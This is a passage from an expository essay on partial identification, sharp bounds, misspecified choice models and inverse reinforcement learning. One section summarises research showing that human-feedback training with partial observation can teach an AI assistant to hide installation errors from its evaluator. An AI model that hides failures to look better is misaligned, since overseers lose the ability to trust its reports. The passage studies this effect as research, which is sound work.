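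Some measurements concern outcomes that people rarely get to choose. *Social comparison affects reward-related brain activity in the human ventral striatum* (2007) describes an experiment in which pairs of people in adjacent scanners earned money for correct estimates. Activity in the ventral striatum depended on how a person's reward compared with the other person's. Most employees cannot choose what their colleagues earn, so we can learn little from their choices about how much they mind a pay gap.

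Researchers can also check a signal against what people say they feel. Spaans, Peters and Crone (2018), in *Neural reward-related reactions to monetary gains for self and charity*, scanned 31 young adults who won money for themselves or a charity by picking between options with unknown outcomes, so their preferences could not be inferred from their picks. On average, winning for the charity alone did not raise activity in the ventral striatum, but the response to these wins was stronger in people who reported more concern for others. This is some evidence that differences in the signal between people can be meaningful, but it depends on people using the rating scales in similar ways. It also does not show that b is the same for everyone.

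## How wrong can the bounds be when an assumption is false?

Sharp bounds are sure to contain the true value only if the assumptions behind them are true. In the vote between A and B, an analyst who takes "strongly" to mean a utility difference of at least 0.5 reports that A's average advantage lies between −0.30 and 0.20. If voters said "strongly" only when the difference was at least 0.8, the true value could be as high as

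0.10 + 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.26.

The analyst's safest estimate is the midpoint, −0.05, with a supposed maximum error of 0.25. It could in fact be wrong by 0.31.

The error can be larger if the two sides use "strongly" differently. Suppose A's supporters say it from 0.8 upwards and B's supporters from 0.2 upwards. The correct range is then −0.24 to 0.44. The analyst would recommend B as the safer choice, but choosing B could lose up to 0.44, while choosing A could lose only up to 0.24.

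### Precision and credibility

In 2003, Charles Manski named this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that researchers often choose assumptions they can't defend because journals and the public reward definite answers. One result is what he calls duelling certitudes, exact predictions that contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions.

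Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, describe a case from research on laws that let citizens carry handguns. Suppose a state passes such a law, and its crime rate is 5 per 1,000 people both before and after. In a neighbouring state without the law, the rate rises from 3 to 4. To find the effect, we need to know what the first state's rate would have been without the law.

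| Assumption | Rate without the law | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changed over time | 5 | None |
| The two states would have had the same rate | 4 | Raised crime by 1 |
| The two states would have had the same change | 6 | Lowered crime by 1 |

Dominitz and Manski suggest replacing such exact equalities with limits on how far each may be from the truth. If each of the three predicted rates is off by at most 1.5, the rate without the law is between 4.5 and 5.5, and the law's effect is at most 0.5 in either direction. People who disagree about which equality is right may still accept this weaker conclusion.

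Weak assumptions also have drawbacks. The statistician William Cochran helped propose worst-case calculations for missing survey answers in 1954, but later judged the results too wide to be useful. Dominitz and Manski point out that a planner who considers too few possibilities will wrongly rule out some good options, while one who considers too many will fail to rule out some bad ones. No formula determines how many possibilities to consider. Manski admits that he cannot define credibility, and notes that the Oxford English Dictionary defines "credible" and "believable" in terms of each other.

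### Evidence that contradicts itself

In the crime example, if each predicted rate could be wrong by less than 1, no rate would be compatible with all three predictions. The identified set would be empty, which would prove that at least one assumption is false.

Combining sources can expose errors in the same way. Suppose a second survey asks the 100 voters what they would pay to get their preferred option, and its answers imply that A's advantage is between 0.22 and 0.35. The ratings implied at most 0.20, so the analyst must have misread the ratings, the payments or both, but can't tell which from the contradiction alone. If "strongly" really meant at least 0.8, the two ranges would overlap between 0.22 and 0.26.

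A slightly different result would have been more dangerous. If the payments had implied a range of 0.18 to 0.35, the analyst would have combined the two sources and reported 0.18 to 0.20. If the true value were 0.26, the midpoint of 0.19 would be wrong by 0.07, seven times the reported maximum error of 0.01. *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020) describes a misleadingly small range as arguably worse than an empty one, and *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) warns that readers may mistake such a range for a sign of very informative data.

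Researchers who use only part of the evidence may also miss the contradiction. Suppose one source implies that A's advantage is at least 0.30, a second that it is at most 0.10, and a third that it is between 0.05 and 0.35. Combining the first and third gives a range of 0.30 to 0.35, while combining the second and third gives 0.05 to 0.10. Both ranges are narrow, but they don't overlap, so at least one must be wrong. *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models* (2020) proves that, for the models it studies, such pairs of conflicting ranges exist whenever the full identified set is empty.

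Assumptions can be false even when the identified set is not empty. Molinari distinguishes assumptions that data could refute from those that can narrow the identified set but never empty it. If the ratings are the only evidence, the analyst's threshold of 0.5 is of the second kind, because it is compatible with every possible pattern of answers. Even when data could refute a false assumption, the data collected may happen not to, as *A general theory of identification* (2020) notes. For example, sales that rose with price would refute the assumption that demand never rises with price. The cinemas' sales of 60 tickets at $6 and 40 at $10 do not refute it, but sales might still have risen with price somewhere between $6 and $10.

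With a small sample, two bounds may also cross by chance. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) therefore calculates the probability that the identified set is empty, given the data. A high probability is strong evidence against the assumptions, but a low one only weakly supports them.

### Which errors about behaviour are harmless?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. It needs a model of how the demonstrator's behaviour depends on what they want, and every simple model is at least partly wrong. In 2024, Skalse and Abate worked out which errors the standard models can tolerate.

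In one standard model, which resembles Bradley–Terry, the demonstrator is more likely to take an action the more long-run reward it brings, and a parameter β sets how strong this tendency is. A learner that assumes the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly, because the error only multiplies the reward function by a constant, though that constant matters when we add up welfare across people. If the learner needs only the best policy, the demonstrator need not follow this model, as long as they take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A learner that assumes perfect behaviour has no such guarantee when that assumption is false.

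Other errors can matter a great deal even when they are tiny, such as an error in the discount rate, which is how much less a person values a reward for each step they have to wait. Suppose the demonstrator's rate is 1% per step and the learner assumes 2%. The learner cannot distinguish the household's real reward function from one that also adds 1,000 points for entering the kitchen and deducts about 1,020 for leaving on the next step. At 2%, the bonus and the deduction cancel out. At 1%, they add up to a loss of about 10 points, so a robot using this reward function might avoid the kitchen even if a visit is worth 5 points to the household. A larger bonus and a matching deduction would produce a larger error.

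A small error about how the world works has a similar effect. The extreme rewards that fitted the delivery robot's demonstrations make the shortcut worth 5 points if it is clear half the time, but 25 if it is clear 51% of the time. Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward function can be almost unrelated to the true one, however small the error in the discount rate or in the odds of each outcome. Their proof covers all the standard models and most others that researchers are likely to propose.

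These worst cases depend on extreme rewards that a learner might never choose, or that known limits on the rewards would rule out. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who found that false models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduce these errors.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. With β = 1, someone who prefers A by 0.004 picks it 50.1% of the time, and someone who prefers B by 0.004 picks A 49.9% of the time. Mistaking one for the other hardly affects welfare, but it counts as a complete error in Skalse and Abate's measure, which ignores the overall size of rewards. They acknowledge that their proof relies on people who are almost indifferent, and suggest excluding such cases.

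Later work has found more favourable conditions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that a single reward function, close to the true one, explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment. With enough data, a system using the learned reward then does about as well in new environments as the demonstrator would. This assumption may fail if the demonstrator has an unexpected discount rate, because the reward function that explains their behaviour can then differ between environments. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning what to do, so it drops the assumption that the observed person behaves the same way throughout.

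A precise result does not show that the model is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a false model of behaviour still yields a well-defined reward function, which may differ from the person's actual one.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Standard training on human feedback assumes that people know what they are judging. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when they don't. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can install normally, install with error messages hidden, or skip the installation. If the log is empty, the evaluator cannot tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure.

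Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. The table compares how good each policy looks with how good it actually is.

| Situation | | Install normally | Hide errors | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 50% of the time; evaluator thinks an empty log means a hidden failure with probability 0.5 | Looks | 2.5 | 3.5 | −3 |
| | Is | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |
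| Succeeds 10% of the time; evaluator thinks an empty log means a hidden failure with probability 0.9 | Looks | −3.5 | −3.9 | −5.4 |
| | Is | −3.5 | −4.4 | 0 |

In the first situation, training teaches the assistant to hide errors, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. In the second, the evaluator is so suspicious of empty logs that the assistant attempts installations that nearly always fail. They call this overjustification, because the assistant accepts a real loss to avoid looking worse than it is. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, and training selects a policy that is not truly the best, that policy must show at least one of these faults, unless the best policy would have looked just as good.

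Developers could try to correct for this by modelling what evaluators believe, but even a perfect model may leave the reward function ambiguous. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant hid errors, so feedback reveals only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each is. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely and the average is 10, both could be worth 10. But a success without hidden errors could also be worth −80 and one with hidden errors 100, in which case the assistant would do best by always hiding errors. More feedback of the same kind cannot rule this out.

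Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated cases where standard training failed. It led to the best policy in three, although they attribute one success to luck because the feedback left the reward ambiguous. They also give an example in which a reward function that fits the corrected model leads to a worse policy than standard training does.

When no ambiguity remains, small errors in the model of evaluators' beliefs provably cause only small errors in the inferred values. This result is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's, but the error can grow quickly if the feedback barely distinguishes between two possibilities.

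Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, made the approach less demanding. Because people are unlikely to have beliefs about every step an AI system took, Lang and Forré model beliefs about broader features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. The model must be flexible enough to represent every set of values and judgments that the true model allows, while leaving no ambiguity of its own, but it doesn't have to match the evaluator's beliefs exactly. A more flexible model is more likely to include the truth but harder to identify from feedback. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from large pretrained AI systems, but their work is theoretical.

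Even evaluators who see everything may misjudge what will happen later. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem and proposes simulating the later consequences of an AI system's advice so that evaluators can consider them when giving feedback.

### Letting the model be wrong by a measured amount

When the data contradict a model, researchers can keep the model but allow for some error. Allen and Rehbeck (2020), in *Counterfactual and Welfare Analysis with an Approximate Model*, do this for purchases by assuming that a buyer's choice may fall short of the best available one by up to ε dollars, perhaps because the buyer settles for something good enough.

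Suppose a town buys 50 cinema tickets a day at $8 and 52 at $9, and treat the town as a single buyer with quasilinear preferences. If it always chose perfectly, buying the two extra tickets at $9 would show that they were worth at least $18 together. Not buying them at $8 would show that they were worth at most $16. No value satisfies both conditions. With an allowance of ε, the range becomes

18 − ε ≤ value of the two extra tickets ≤ 16 + ε.

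The smallest ε that makes the purchases consistent is $1 a day, a tiny share of the more than $400 that the town spends.

Allen and Rehbeck then assume that choices in new situations are wrong by no more than this smallest ε. Under this assumption, the town would buy at most 51 tickets at a price of $10. Estimates of how a new price affects welfare have to include ε twice, because both past and future choices may not be the best ones.

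They applied the method to American drivers' gasoline purchases in 2001. Under several reasonable ways of smoothing the data, purchases did not always fall as the price rose, so the exact model would have given no answer. A small ε was enough to fit the data, and the welfare bounds were narrow however they smoothed it. The bounds on how much gasoline people would buy at new prices depended much more on the smoothing.

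Using the smallest ε can make results look too precise. In the cinema example, ε = 1 implies that the two tickets are worth exactly $17, while ε = 2 gives a range of $16 to $18. Allen and Rehbeck let analysts use a larger ε, and accept that the smallest one may be too small if a new situation is very different from the old ones. The smallest ε also measures only how inconsistent choices are, so it may be zero for a shopper who overlooks the same good product every time. Armstrong and Mindermann identified the most general form of this problem.

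### How false must an assumption be?

When nobody knows the right allowance, an analyst can report how large it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. For example, the conclusion that the two extra tickets are worth at most $20 holds until ε exceeds $4, which is four times the smallest value that fits the data. Kang and Vasserman's robustness measures apply the same idea to the shape of a demand curve.

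In the vote, the analyst recommended B because it had the smaller possible loss. Suppose each voter's threshold for "strongly" may differ from 0.5 by up to δ. The range for A's average advantage is then

−0.30 − 0.2·δ to 0.20 + 0.8·δ.

B remains the safer choice as long as δ is below 1/6, which means thresholds between about 0.33 and 0.67. No threshold makes A the safer choice if everyone shares it. The recommendation therefore depends much more on whether voters use the word in the same way than on whether the analyst chooses the right threshold, so calibration questions that compare voters' thresholds would be a good use of money.

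Several assumptions may fail at once. Allen and Rehbeck compare their test to Matthew Masten and Alexandre Poirier's breakdown frontiers, which are the weakest combinations of assumptions that still support a conclusion. Suppose the analyst promises that choosing B will lose no more than 0.30 on average, but some voters may have ticked the wrong option. A voter who seems to prefer B strongly might then prefer A by 1.

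| Voters' thresholds for "strongly" | Wrong votes the promise can survive |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 4 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.375 to 0.625 | 0 |

Each assumption on its own leaves some room for error, but a moderate failure of both is enough to break the promise.

A planner still has to decide which failures to take seriously. Dominitz and Manski propose giving each possibility a weight between 0 and 1 instead of including or excluding it. Unlike probabilities, the weights don't have to add up to 1. The planner multiplies each option's regret under each possibility by that possibility's weight, then chooses the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

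Suppose the planner gives full weight to everything in the analyst's range, and a weight of 0.5 to the case where A's supporters have a threshold of 0.8 and B's supporters have one of 0.2. Choosing A could lose 0.30. Choosing B could lose 0.20 in the analyst's range or 0.44 in the other case, which counts as 0.22 after weighting. B remains the better choice until the weight exceeds about 0.68. Dominitz and Manski leave the weights to the planner's judgement, and want to study whether decision makers find them useful.
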